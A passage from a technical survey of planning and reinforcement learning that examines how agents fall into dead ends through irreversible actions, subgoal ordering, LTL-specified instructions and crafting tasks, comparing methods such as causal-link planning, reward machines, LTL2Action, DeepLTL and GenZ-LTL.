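Koehler and Hoffmann did not look for forced orderings separately, because most of the benchmark domains in use around 2000 had none. In these domains, each action typically has an inverse, such as stacking and unstacking a block. If the agent can always get back to the initial state, it can follow any valid plan from there, so a solvable problem has no dead ends. The few actions without an inverse, such as inflating a tyre, created no dead ends because they deleted nothing the agent needed later.

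The widespread use of such problems, which they describe as "perhaps unconscious", also limits what the results show, since a planner could do well on most of these benchmarks without ever facing a choice it couldn't undo. *The FF Planning System* (2011) gives a similar guarantee that its method, which commits to each improvement as it finds it, always finds a solution if the task has no dead ends. Many benchmark tasks provably had none.

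Other papers included problems in which the agent can't always return to an earlier state, such as register assignment and a robot crossing a road. Koehler and Hoffmann also considered a blocks world in which the agent can't unstack blocks. There the agent must build from the bottom up, and their tests find this order.

### Protecting a fact until a step has used it

Partial-order planners collect the steps of a plan and constrain their order only where needed, so they don't need an order of goals. When one step supplies a fact that another step needs, the planner records a causal link between the two. A threat is any other step that deletes the fact and could come between them. The planner removes the threat by placing that step before the supplier or after the step that uses the fact. If neither works, it tries a different partial plan.

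In the flat, the initial state supplies the fact "has keys", which the step of taking the lamp needs. Returning the keys deletes this fact, so it is a threat to the causal link between the two. No step can come before the initial state, so returning the keys has to come after taking the lamp. The planner gets this order from one causal link, without comparing the two goals.

Two links are enough to fix the order of moves in the Sussman anomaly. C must be clear to be moved off A, and putting B on C would cover it, so C has to move first. B must also be clear to be moved, so A goes on top of B only after B has moved. Dyer, in *CS 540 Lecture Notes*, points out that the first and last steps of the resulting plan serve "A on B", while the steps in between serve "B on C".

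Causal links also handle the problem with four actions. Achieving B deletes D, so the agent must first use D to get E, and can then achieve B at any point. In the register problem, the program must save a value before overwriting it. In both cases the planner protects only the fact that would be lost, and only for as long as a later step needs it.

None of this avoids the worst-case result, because the planner may still have to try a huge number of partial plans. But if it reaches a dead end while searching, it loses only computing time. An agent that acts before it has a complete plan can't back out in the same way, so it needs some warning before it takes a step that puts the goal out of reach.

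### Detecting dead ends and irreversible actions

Many planners estimate how far they are from the goal by solving a simplified problem in which actions never delete anything. This removes the effect that makes an early choice irreversible. At the start in the flat, the simplified problem takes two steps in either order, so the estimate doesn't favour taking the lamp first. Once the keys are gone, the planner detects the dead end because no action brings them back.

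In some domains, the planner doesn't recognise the dead end even then. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) describes two planes that block each other at an airport. In the simplified problem, the space between them stays free even after a plane moves into it, so they can pass "across" each other. Other planes can still move, so the planner may search for a long time before it runs out of moves to try.

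Later planners use each dead end they find to identify others. *PRP Rebooted* (2023) removes facts from the description of a dead end for as long as the remaining facts still show that the goal is unreachable, so the shortened description applies to many states. It then traces those states back through the actions that lead to them.

*Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) deals with actions that can have several outcomes. To find the dead ends, its procedure marks every state without a path to the goal and removes every action that might lead to a marked state. It repeats this until nothing changes, since removing actions can cut off further states. The marked states are then exactly the dead ends. The procedure has to go through all the states, and the method applies it to sampled training problems.

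Another approach is to ask which actions the agent can undo. Chrpa, Faber and Morak note in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (2021) that reversible actions can't lead to dead ends. Deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-complete in general, so they study the narrower question of whether one fixed sequence of actions undoes it in every state. If the action changes only things that its preconditions mention, a planner can answer this by looking at those things alone. For example, if a truck drives from A to B on a one-way road, the planner only needs to check whether other roads lead back to A, and can ignore any packages.

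*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, July 2026) extends the question of whether an action can be undone to general action descriptions such as "load any package into any truck". No algorithm can answer this question in every case when it is restricted to states that meet an arbitrary logical condition. Deciding whether a single sequence of actions always undoes the action is no harder for general descriptions than for individual actions.

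Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from a benchmark suite in which outcomes can vary. They certified 158 as irreversible and found at least a possible way back for 900, which left 813 unclassified. For 383 of the 900, they put an upper limit on the cost of undoing the action. So irreversible actions occur in current benchmarks, though this suite differs from the one Koehler and Hoffmann used. An unclassified action isn't necessarily irreversible. In the blocks domain, the tests left 185 of 190 actions unclassified.

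In the flat, the agent can undo neither action, so even a perfect test of reversibility wouldn't determine which to take first. The agent also has to know which of the two puts a goal out of reach.

This knowledge can be built into the heuristic, a number that guides the search and is lower for states that look closer to the goal. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), which has language models write heuristics as programs, uses two conditions from earlier work. Every state that is neither a goal nor a dead end must have at least one action that lowers the number, and no action that lowers the number may lead to a dead end. An agent that always moves to a lower number then reaches the goal without search. In the flat example, counting the goals still to be achieved fails the second condition, because taking the lamp and returning the keys both lower the count from 2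 to 1, but returning the keys first leads to a dead end.

An agent can also learn which states to avoid, if it sees enough dead ends in training. In Spanner, a standard planning domain, an agent collects spanners along a one-way path to a gate, where it has to tighten some nuts. Each spanner works only once, and the agent can't go back for any it left behind. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports that learned policies failed when there were more spanners or nuts than in training, even though the features they used were sufficient to detect the dead ends. A version that calculated the value of every state exactly, including dead ends, solved all the test problems. The exact calculation is feasible only for small problems, but its success suggests that the original training sampled too few dead ends.

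A planner that divides a task into subgoals still needs such warnings. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) guides search with landmarks, which are subgoals that every successful plan must achieve at some point. In one of its test domains, a car has a 50% chance of a flat tyre on every move, and only some locations have a spare. In domains like this, greedily pursuing a badly placed landmark can quickly make the planner fail, even though every solution includes that landmark.

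## Two identical targets behind locking doors: subgoals pursued one at a time

An agent that splits a task into subgoals can have the right subgoals in the right order and still fail. The agent can often achieve a subgoal in more than one way, and each way may leave it somewhere different. If a method treats all these ways as equally good, the agent chooses between them without regard to what it has to do next.

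Splitting a task helps in practice because short subtasks are easier to learn than a long task with a reward only at the end. The agent can also reuse a subtask policy, which is a policy learned for one subgoal alone. For example, a taxi agent can use the same policy for driving to a given place when it fetches a passenger and when it delivers one.

### When the wrong choice only costs time

The taxi example comes from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), which distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy for an agent whose programmer has split its task into subtasks. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest return of all policies that fit the split. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy only has to be the best for that subtask, given the policies of any smaller subtasks it uses.

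Suppose a robot in the left of two rooms has to reach a goal in the right one. Two doors connect the rooms, and each move gives a reward of −1. The first subtask ends when the robot leaves through either door, and the second ends at the goal. The lower door is three moves from the robot and six from the goal, while the upper door is five moves from the robot and two from the goal. If both doors count equally in the first subtask, the robot takes the lower one because it is nearer, and needs nine moves in total instead of seven. Its policy is recursively optimal, because neither subtask could be done faster, but it isn't hierarchically optimal.

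Dietterich corrects this by giving each exit a separate value, −2 for the upper one and −6 for the lower. The robot then compares 5 + 2 with 3 + 6 and takes the upper door. But the programmer has to guess these values. Dean and Lin showed in 1995 that an algorithm can start from guesses and correct them until the policy is hierarchically optimal. The algorithm has to solve the subtasks again after each correction, so it isn't always faster than learning the whole task without splitting it. In practice, Dietterich gave every successful ending a value of 0 and every other ending a fixed penalty, such as −100. This worked well on the problems tested, though it again makes all successful endings count equally.

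The problem arises only if a subtask can end in more than one state. According to Dietterich, nobody had noticed it because earlier work used subtasks with a single end state. When two exits are equally far away, they tie within the subtask, and the tie-breaking rule determines where the next subtask begins. Dietterich's algorithm breaks such ties by a fixed order of actions. This ensures that learning converges to a single policy, but the order is arbitrary, so it may lead the agent to the worse exit.

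The same thing happens in an example from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), where an agent has to bring coffee to an office. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages that a designer writes to define the reward. Events move the machine from one stage to another, and the current stage determines what earns a reward. In this example, the machine starts in a "no coffee" stage and moves to a "has coffee" stage when the agent reaches a coffee station. Reaching the office then earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration along the way ends the attempt with no reward.

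One of the paper's methods learns a subtask policy for each move between stages, and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. The coffee policy gets a bonus when the machine enters the "has coffee" stage, so it goes to the nearest coffee station, even though using the other one would make the whole trip to the office shorter. The higher-level policy can't fix this, because if the agent has to deliver both coffee and mail, it can choose which to fetch first but not which coffee station to use.

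The agent can avoid the problem by learning a single policy that takes into account both its surroundings and the machine's stage. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning then converges to an optimal policy, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. To speed up learning, they let the agent reuse each experience for every stage. If it walks into the office without coffee, it also learns from what would have happened if it had been carrying coffee. The convergence guarantee still holds, so the agent can learn quickly without a subtask policy that ignores the rest of the trip.

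A bonus for getting coffee isn't harmful in itself, either. Toro Icarte and colleagues also use a known form of bonus that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the discounted bonuses are summed over a whole attempt, all the Φ terms cancel except the first and last. If Φ is zero when the task ends, every finished trip from the same start gets the same total bonus, whichever station the agent used.

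### The same choice when the doors lock

Vaezipoor and colleagues describe a small grid in which an agent that chooses the wrong target can't complete its task. The grid has two rooms with a blue square in each. One room also has a red square and the other a green one. The doors lock when the agent enters, so it can visit only one room. At the start of each attempt, the agent gets one of two equally likely instructions: go to blue and then green, or go to blue and then red.

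Suppose a myopic agent, which considers only its next subgoal, has learned to go to the room with the red square whenever its subgoal is blue. If the instruction is "blue, then red", it enters that room, the door locks, and it reaches the blue square. Its next subgoal, the red square, is in the same room, so the agent completes the task.

If the instruction is "blue, then green", the agent makes the same moves up to the blue square. Its next subgoal is green, which is in the other room. No sequence of moves leads there, so the agent wanders until it runs out of time.

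Vaezipoor and colleagues report that a myopic policy succeeds in only 50% of tasks here. This follows from what the policy has to go on. Until the agent reaches blue, its subgoal is the same under both instructions, so it must enter the red room with the same probability, q, in both cases. It completes a fraction q of the "blue, then red" tasks and 1 − q of the "blue, then green" tasks. The average is

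½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

The result is the same for every q, so it doesn't matter whether the agent breaks ties at random or always picks the same room. Moving one of the blue squares closer removes the tie but doesn't help either, because the agent then goes to the closer square under both instructions.

The failure comes from how the agent achieves the first subgoal, as with the register swap in planning. A forced ordering doesn't explain it, because both runs achieve the first subgoal first. The failing agent is in a dead end as soon as the door locks, before it reaches the blue square. A count of completed subgoals would therefore go up after the task was already lost.

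Exit values like Dietterich's would solve this for a single instruction. For "blue, then green", the blue square in the green room should have a positive value and the other blue square should have a value of zero. For "blue, then red", these values should be swapped. No fixed pair of values works for both instructions, so the policy for reaching blue has to take the rest of the instruction into account. This makes the policy harder to reuse, because "reach blue" is no longer the same subtask in every instruction.

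### Making the remaining instruction part of the state

Vaezipoor and colleagues write their instructions in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing what should happen over time. Its building blocks are events that the agent can detect, such as standing on a blue square. LTL combines them using "and", "or" and "not", along with the terms "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". In this language, "go to blue, then green" becomes

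eventually (blue and eventually green).

If the order doesn't matter, the instruction is "eventually blue and eventually green". If the agent must stay off blue squares, the instruction is "always not blue".

LTL can also express a forced ordering. In the corridor with the bridge, where taking A first puts B out of reach, a designer could write "not A until B". An agent that takes A first would violate this instruction immediately. A designer who doesn't know about the bridge could write "eventually A and eventually B". Like a reward for holding both resources, this favours taking B first because only that order gets both.

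The agent gets a reward of 1 when it satisfies the instruction, −1 when it violates it, and 0 otherwise. As in the corridor, the agent's position alone doesn't determine the reward, because standing on a green square completes the task only if the agent has already visited a blue one. Vaezipoor and colleagues solve this with progression, which rewrites the instruction after every step so that only the unfinished part remains.

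Progression replaces each event in the instruction with "true" if it is happening now and "false" if it isn't. For "eventually X", it allows for two possibilities, that X starts now or that it still lies ahead. The example instruction changes as follows:

| What happens | Remaining instruction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moves across empty squares | eventually (blue and eventually green) | 0 |
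| It reaches a blue square | eventually green | 0 |
| It reaches a green square | true | 1 |

When the agent reaches the blue square, "blue and eventually green" becomes "true and eventually green", which simplifies to "eventually green". The rules also keep the option of visiting blue again later and then green, but this is redundant because any run that does so also satisfies "eventually green". If the instruction is "not A until B", taking A first turns it into "false", and the agent gets −1.

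The agent's state is then its surroundings and the remaining instruction. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy based on this state has the same expected return as the best policy based on the entire history. The agent can therefore forget what it did earlier, as long as it keeps the rewritten instruction.

Outside the two rooms, "blue, then green" and "blue, then red" now belong to different states, so the agent can act differently in each. Under "blue, then green", entering the red room has a value of zero because no reward can follow. Entering the green room has a positive value for any discount factor above zero, so an optimal policy always picks the correct door.

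Including the later subgoal in the policy's input solves the problem of the doors. Progression only removes the need for memory. Kuo and colleagues had proposed a different method in 2020, in which the agent keeps the original instruction and uses a neural network with memory to track what it has done. In principle, that agent could also choose the right room, though its learning problem is harder.

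Progression also uses only the logic of the instruction and has no information about the doors. When the agent locks itself in the red room, "eventually green" doesn't turn into "false", because the logic doesn't rule out a green square later. The agent gets 0 rather than −1, and the attempt continues until time runs out. The agent has to learn from experience that this room leads to no reward under this instruction.

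### What the experiments measured

In the grid with locking doors, the agent trained by Vaezipoor and colleagues earned the maximum reward. Their main experiments used larger environments without such doors. One is a 7-by-7 grid with twelve letters, each on two squares, so the agent often has to choose between two copies of the same target. In partially ordered tasks, the agent has to visit several sequences of letters, which it can interleave. Avoidance tasks also forbid some letters, and which ones are forbidden changes as the agent progresses. There are more than 5 × 10³⁹ possible partially ordered tasks and more than 970 million possible avoidance tasks, so the agent had seen very few of the test tasks before.

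They compared their method, LTL2Action, with three other agents. The first had a memory but ignored the instructions, which tested whether a single policy could do well on all of them. The second, the myopic agent, knew for each letter whether reaching it would advance the instruction, have no effect, or make the instruction impossible to satisfy. In the grid with the doors, this information is the same for both instructions until the agent reaches blue. The third had the full original instruction and a memory, but no progression. The table shows the average total reward, with the average discounted return in brackets, for every agent except the one that ignored the instructions.

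| Tasks | LTL2Action | Myopic | No progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially ordered | 1.00 (0.47) | 1.00 (0.40) | 0.87 (0.24) |
| Partially ordered, longer sequences | 0.99 (0.19) | 0.98 (0.14) | 0.24 (0.02) |
| Avoidance | 0.98 (0.66) | 0.82 (0.42) | 0.32 (0.22) |
| Avoidance, longer sequences | 0.98 (0.33) | 0.41 (0.01) | −0.03 (−0.01) |
| Avoidance, more parallel sequences | 0.57 (0.14) | 0.32 (−0.05) | −0.35 (−0.16) |

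In partially ordered tasks, visiting the wrong copy of a letter only delays the agent. The myopic agent completed as many of these tasks as LTL2Action, but its discounted return was lower (0.40 versus 0.47). With a discount factor of 0.94, that difference corresponds to two or three extra steps per task.

In avoidance tasks, a wrong step can end the attempt. The myopic agent's total reward of 0.82 means it completed between 82% and 91% of these tasks, depending on how many of its failures were violations (−1) and how many were timeouts (0). One possible reason for the failures is that a new letter can become forbidden once the agent reaches its current subgoal. An agent that ignores what comes after that subgoal may pick a copy of its target that leaves it no safe path onward.

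Vaezipoor and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect a myopic agent to cope better with unfamiliar instructions, because it has less to learn. It did learn faster at first, but LTL2Action overtook it. LTL2Action's advantage depended on the kind of neural network that processed the instruction. The version in the table uses a graph neural network, which follows the instruction's branching structure. Another version, which processed the instruction as a string of symbols, scored 0.40 on avoidance tasks with longer sequences, about the same as the myopic agent. The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists for the combined state, but training may not find one that works for instructions unlike those used in training.

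### Choosing among whole sequences

Later methods try to account for future subgoals without requiring the agent to interpret a whole formula. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) makes each "option", the policy for one subgoal, depend on the list of subgoals still to come. An agent told to reach blue can then choose a different room if green comes next than if red does. Training starts with single subgoals and moves on to longer sequences once the agent succeeds often enough. For each attempt, the algorithm generates several random sequences and picks the one with the lowest estimated value, so the agent practises what it is worst at.

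Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *DeepLTL*, note that this method covers only part of LTL. It can't handle conjunctions or tasks that go on forever, such as alternating between two places, but their method can handle both. They train a policy on random sequences in which each element specifies what to reach and what to avoid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and −1 for doing something forbidden.

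When the agent receives an instruction, a program converts it into a Büchi automaton, which tracks progress much like a reward machine but can also represent endless tasks. The program lists the sequences that would satisfy the instruction, and the agent follows the one with the highest learned value from where it is. The agent chooses again each time the automaton moves to a new stage.

With the locking doors, "blue, then green" gives only one sequence. The policy's input contains both colours, so training can teach the policy to enter the green room. If the instruction were "blue, then either red or green", there would be two sequences, and the agent would take the one with the higher value. Jackermeier and Abate illustrate such a choice with an agent that may go to either green or yellow but must never touch blue. It should go to yellow, the safer of the two.

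The experiments compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action and with GCRL-LTL, a myopic method published by Qiu and colleagues in 2023. On two of five complex tasks in the letter grid, both DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded every time, but DeepLTL averaged 12 steps on one and 9 on the other, while GCRL-LTL averaged 21 and 26. In a second environment, where a simulated robot drives between coloured zones, DeepLTL completed between 90% and 98% of attempts, depending on the task, and GCRL-LTL completed between 85% and 89%. LTL2Action completed between 14% and 93%, even though its policy has access to the entire remaining instruction.

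Jackermeier and Abate discount every step so that the agent finishes quickly, and they accept that it may be slightly less likely to finish at all. Suppose a 10-step route succeeds 95% of the time and a 20-step route always succeeds. At γ = 0.99, the risky route is worth 0.87 and the safe one 0.83, so the agent chooses the risky route. They mention an alternative that discounts only visits to the automaton's accepting stages. It doesn't penalise the longer route, so it suits a designer who cares more about avoiding a permanent failure than about speed.

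### Switching subgoals after a door has locked

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, go back to a policy that depends only on the current subgoal and on what to avoid meanwhile. They argue that policies like DeepLTL's do worse when a sequence is longer than those they trained on. A policy that only ever has one subgoal doesn't have this problem. Their method, GenZ-LTL, had the highest success rates in their tests:

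| Tasks | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, tasks from the DeepLTL paper | 98% | 87% | 62% |
| Letter grid, more complex tasks | 95% | 76% | 24% |
| Coloured zones, tasks from the DeepLTL paper | 99% | 91% | 57% |
| Coloured zones, more complex tasks | 98% | 87% | 12% |

These results don't show that ignoring later subgoals is harmless, since neither environment has doors that lock. Unlike DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL also treats avoiding forbidden events as a strict constraint and simplifies the agent's observations to what it should reach and avoid, whatever the colours. Guo and colleagues found that both changes improved performance. The set-up may also have contributed, since they measured success rates of 81% to 91% for DeepLTL on the letter-grid tasks from the DeepLTL paper, while Jackermeier and Abate had reported 97% to 100%.

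There are also signs of the milder drawback. On the coloured-zone tasks from the DeepLTL paper, GenZ-LTL's successful runs averaged 255 steps, compared with 220 for DeepLTL. But on the more complex tasks GenZ-LTL was faster, with 409 steps against 505.

GenZ-LTL can also give up on a subgoal that takes too long and switch to another that would also advance the instruction. The time limit is the longest that any subgoal took at the end of training, plus a margin. Guo and colleagues tested this with an instruction to avoid yellow until reaching either magenta or a spot that is both blue and green. The blue and green zones never overlapped, but they were closer than magenta, so the agent usually tried the impossible subgoal first. The other methods got stuck on it, while GenZ-LTL timed out and went to magenta.

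Switching works in this test because, after the failed attempt, the agent has still stayed off yellow and can reach magenta as easily as before. With locking doors, whether switching works depends on the instruction.

Suppose the instruction is "blue, then green", and GenZ-LTL enters the red room. It reaches the blue square, then times out trying to reach green. No other subgoal would advance the instruction, so it reports failure. Its success rate over the two instructions is still 50%, because before it reaches the first blue square, it has the same information as any other myopic agent.

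If the instruction is "blue, then either red or green", the agent may also try green first and time out, but it can then switch to red, which is in the same room, and finish late instead of failing. Switching only helps if the agent can still reach the alternative. If the alternative to green is a yellow square outside the rooms, the locked door blocks the way to both.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, because their method solves subgoals greedily, it can report failure on an instruction the agent could have satisfied. They suggest that an agent that can restart in the same environment could try every possible sequence of subgoals. But this might not be enough for "blue, then green". Both blue squares count as the same event, so there is only one sequence to try, and an agent that always makes the same moves would lock itself in the red room again.

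A designer could give the two squares different names, such as "left blue" and "right blue", so that there are two sequences, one of which would succeed. Without a fresh start, the new names wouldn't help GenZ-LTL, because it compares the two squares only as immediate subgoals and has no basis for choosing the one next to green. The designer could instead add "never enter the red room" to the instruction, which GenZ-LTL would treat as a strict constraint, but someone would have to know in advance that the doors lock and which room is the wrong one.

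An agent could reconsider its choice of subgoal at every step instead of waiting for the subgoal to time out. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study how much return an agent loses by always finishing a subtask before choosing another. This matters when chance events can make a different subtask better partway through. In their example grid, where each step gives a reward of −1, an agent that trains and acts without interrupting its subtasks has an expected return of −12. If it keeps the same learned policy but reconsiders at every step, the return improves to −11. If it also trains on the assumption that it will reconsider at every step, the return reaches −8. Training on that assumption but acting without reconsidering gives the worst return, −14.

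Liu and Jing prove that reconsidering never lowers the return of an optimal higher-level policy in a hierarchy with only two levels (a policy that chooses subtasks, and the subtasks themselves). It can lower the return when there are more levels. Their analysis keeps the subtask policies fixed, so reconsidering doesn't correct a subtask policy that heads for the wrong blue square. If "reach blue" is the only available subtask, an agent that reconsiders will choose it again at every step. If each blue square has its own subtask, a higher-level policy with access to the whole instruction can choose the right one from the start. Reconsidering would then help only if something pushed the agent off course before it went through a door.

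## Crafting tasks: materials that are used up and steps that pay at once

An agent can put a goal out of reach by using up something the goal requires, just as a locked door can cut it off from a place. This happens easily in crafting games, where the agent gathers materials, turns them into tools and uses the tools to reach other materials. Some steps in these games give an immediate reward but are useless or harmful for the rest of the task.

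### Recipes that consume their ingredients

*Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) describes a Minecraft-inspired crafting game that later work calls CraftWorld. The agent moves around a grid, picks up raw materials and takes them to crafting stations. For example, to get a gold nugget across water, it must collect wood and iron, turn them into a bridge and cross. The only reward comes at the end. On the hardest tasks, which take four or five such steps, an agent that starts by moving at random essentially never finds the reward.

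Their solution is to give the agent the order of the subtasks. Each task comes with a "sketch", a list of subtask names with no explanation of what they mean. The agent learns one policy per name and trains them all on the reward for the whole task. The agent completed 89% of the crafting tasks, compared with 49% for a single policy that received the whole sketch as input. On two tasks left out of training, the success rates were 77% and 1%, respectively. But whoever writes a sketch must already know an order that works.

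Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, use a version with two kinds of bridge and write the recipes as planning actions:

| Action | Requires | Produces | Consumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get wood, iron or grass | nothing | the material | nothing |
| Use the factory | wood and iron | iron bridge | wood and iron |
| Use the toolshed | wood and grass | rope bridge | wood and grass |
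| Use the workbench | wood | stick | wood |
| Use the toolshed for an axe | stick and iron | axe | stick and iron |
| Get gold | either bridge | gold | nothing |
| Get the gem | axe | gem | nothing |

No action turns a bridge back into wood, so building one is irreversible. But getting wood has no preconditions, so the agent can always fetch more, and building a bridge doesn't lead to a dead end.

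### One piece of wood and two things to build

In an invented variant, the near bank of a river has plenty of iron and grass but only one tree, which yields one piece of wood. A gem on the same bank requires an axe, and gold on the far bank requires a bridge. Each treasure gives a reward of 1. The axe and the bridge both need the wood, since making the axe starts with a stick.

Suppose the agent can reach either the gem in 10 steps or the gold in 14, but not both. At γ = 0.95, the gem is worth 0.95⁹, or 0.63, and the gold 0.95¹³, or 0.51, so the agent makes the axe for the gem and gives up the gold.

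Now add a second tree on the far bank, also with one piece of wood. An agent that builds the bridge first collects the gold at step 14. It then picks up the second piece of wood, walks back, makes the axe and reaches the gem at, say, step 30. This is worth 0.95¹³ + 0.95²⁹, or 0.74, while making the axe first is still worth 0.63. To get both the gold and the gem, the agent must now build the bridge before making the axe, because an agent that makes the axe first has no wood for a bridge and the only remaining tree is across the water.

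The recipes are the same in both versions, so the agent can't work out the order from them alone. It also needs to know where the wood is. Its inventory isn't a sufficient state either, because an agent carrying nothing may or may not have a tree left within reach.

### Preconditions with AND, OR and NOT

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies* (Sohn, Oh and Lee, 2018), the agent receives a subtask graph that describes such dependencies. The graph lists each subtask, its reward, and its precondition, which combines other subtasks using AND, OR and NOT. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that has to make a meal. If only one egg is left, the robot can't make both an omelette and an egg sandwich.

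For the river with two trees, the important preconditions could be:

| Subtask | Precondition |
|---|---|
| Build a bridge | near wood AND (iron OR grass) AND NOT stick |
| Get the far wood | bridge |
| Make a stick | (near wood AND NOT bridge) OR far wood |

A subtask is eligible if its precondition holds and the agent hasn't executed it yet. Executing an eligible subtask gives its reward, and trying an ineligible one gives nothing. Completed subtasks stay completed until the end of the attempt, so the agent can't undo a violated NOT condition. Making the stick first therefore rules out the bridge for the rest of the attempt. Building the bridge first rules out one way of making a stick, but the OR in the stick's precondition leaves another.

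Sohn and colleagues also add "distractors" to some graphs. A distractor is a subtask that no other subtask requires and that the preconditions of some subtasks exclude with a NOT. Executing one may give an immediate reward but make more valuable subtasks ineligible. The stick isn't a distractor, because the axe requires it. It would be one if making it gave a small reward and led to nothing else.

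The agent has the whole graph, so it doesn't lack information about what blocks what. It still has to work out what each step will make possible or impossible later, within a limited number of moves. Sohn and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the next subtask:

- The greedy agent takes the eligible subtask with the largest immediate reward.
- GRProp (graph reward propagation) scores each subtask by how much completing it would raise the total reward, including rewards it helps to unlock.
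- NSGS (neural subtask graph solver) is a neural network that first learns to imitate GRProp and then improves through reinforcement learning. It also observes the map, so it can take distances into account.

GRProp's score shows how an agent can avoid a distractor without searching through sequences of steps. The method counts half of a subtask's reward when the subtask becomes eligible and the other half when the agent executes it. It also replaces AND and OR with smooth functions, so that a subtask gets some credit for helping to meet a precondition even while other parts are missing. Suppose a distractor gives 0.2 and blocks a subtask worth 2. Its score is then

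½ × 0.2 − ½ × 2 × s = 0.1 − s,

where s is how strongly the smoothed precondition responds to the distractor. If s is more than 0.1, the score is negative, and GRProp becomes less likely to choose the distractor. The greedy agent's rule uses only the 0.2.

The experiments used two grid worlds. In Mining, the graphs follow Minecraft recipes and have 10 to 26 subtasks in 4 to 10 layers. The agent can use an item repeatedly after picking it up once, so materials never run out and a poor order only wastes time. In Playground, the graphs are random, some objects move, and preconditions can include NOT. The agents trained on 200 Mining graphs and 500 Playground graphs, then were tested on 440 other Mining graphs and 2,000 other Playground graphs.

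The Playground scores below run from 0 for choosing eligible subtasks at random to 1 for an exhaustive search. Exhaustive search took too much computation in Mining, so the Mining column shows the average reward.

| Agent | Playground, 13 subtasks, 4 layers | 15 subtasks, 4 layers | 16 subtasks, 5 layers | 16 subtasks, 6 layers | Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGS | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 8.19 |
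| GRProp | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 6.16 |
| Greedy | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 3.39 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.79 |

The greedy agent did best on the six-layer Playground graphs, where the other two did worst. These were the only Playground graphs in the table without distractors, but they also differed in size and shape, so we can't tell the cause from this comparison alone. In another test, Sohn and colleagues varied one feature at a time. The greedy agent did reasonably well on graphs with only AND and OR, and worse when they added NOT conditions or distractors. It often executed distractors, both those that blocked other subtasks and those that only used up time.

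In one Playground run, three distractors gave immediate rewards while the useful early subtasks gave none. The greedy agent executed the distractors, which made the subtask with the largest reward impossible. GRProp and NSGS avoided the distractors and completed that subtask. In Mining, the greedy agent's mistake was milder. It went after small rewards for items such as string and a bow instead of making a stone pickaxe early, which would have let it collect other materials sooner.

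Even with the graph, an agent could struggle to learn how to use it. A version of NSGS that skipped the imitation stage and learned only from rewards scored between 0.05 and 0.11 on the Playground graphs, below the greedy agent. Search works but takes many simulations. On the 15-subtask graphs, the exhaustive search needed about 648 million, while a tree search that used NSGS to choose promising continuations scored about 0.97 with 33,000.

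*Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020) drops the assumption that the agent receives the graph. Its agent explores for several episodes and records which subtasks were eligible for each set of completed ones. It then fits a decision tree to each subtask's record, converts the trees into a graph and uses GRProp to act on it. A bonus for new combinations of completed subtasks encourages wide exploration. The method suits settings with several attempts, because the agent can execute a distractor in one attempt, learn what the distractor blocks, and avoid it in the next.

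### Rewards that commit the agent to one plan

A designer can also use a planner to turn the recipes into a reward, as *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* does to guide an agent's learning. Varricchione and colleagues build on this with reward machines, in which the current stage of the task determines what earns a reward. The machine's stages follow a plan, and the agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. However, the agent has to follow whichever plan the planner found.

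Suppose the plan is "get wood, get iron, use the factory". An agent that starts beside the iron may pick it up first, but the reward machine doesn't advance because the plan puts wood first, so the agent has to get iron again later. A partial-order plan, which fixes the order only where necessary, allows wood and iron in either order. It still excludes the rope bridge, even if grass is nearby and the iron is far away.

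A maximally permissive reward machine covers all the partial-order plans for the goal. The agent can advance through any of them, and learns from experience which is quickest from where it starts. Varricchione and colleagues prove that, in every state, the best policies under the three kinds of machine compare as follows:

value with all plans ≥ value with one partial-order plan ≥ value with one sequence.

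The proof is that a machine that allows more plans still allows every policy that a narrower machine allows. This argument applies to the second inequality only if the sequence is one of the orders that the partial-order plan permits. Otherwise, a sequence for a rope bridge could do better than a partial-order plan for an iron bridge if the agent starts near grass.

The machine with all plans may still exclude the best way of reaching the goal if the planning model leaves something out. A second theorem adds a condition called goal-adequacy. The model must be able to express the goal, and a policy that reaches the goal in the fewest steps must pass through the stages of at least one of the plans, in a permitted order. If this holds, the best policy under the machine is also the best for the task. The condition fails if, for example, a rope bridge would be quickest but the model doesn't include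 grass.

The condition doesn't require every plan to work, which matters in the variant with two trees. The standard recipes put no limit on getting wood, so a planner that relies on them doesn't account for the near bank having only one piece. A plan to get both treasures has to include getting wood twice. Making a stick and building a bridge each delete the fact "has wood", so the agent has to finish one before it gets the wood for the other. Even a partial-order plan must therefore specify which comes first.

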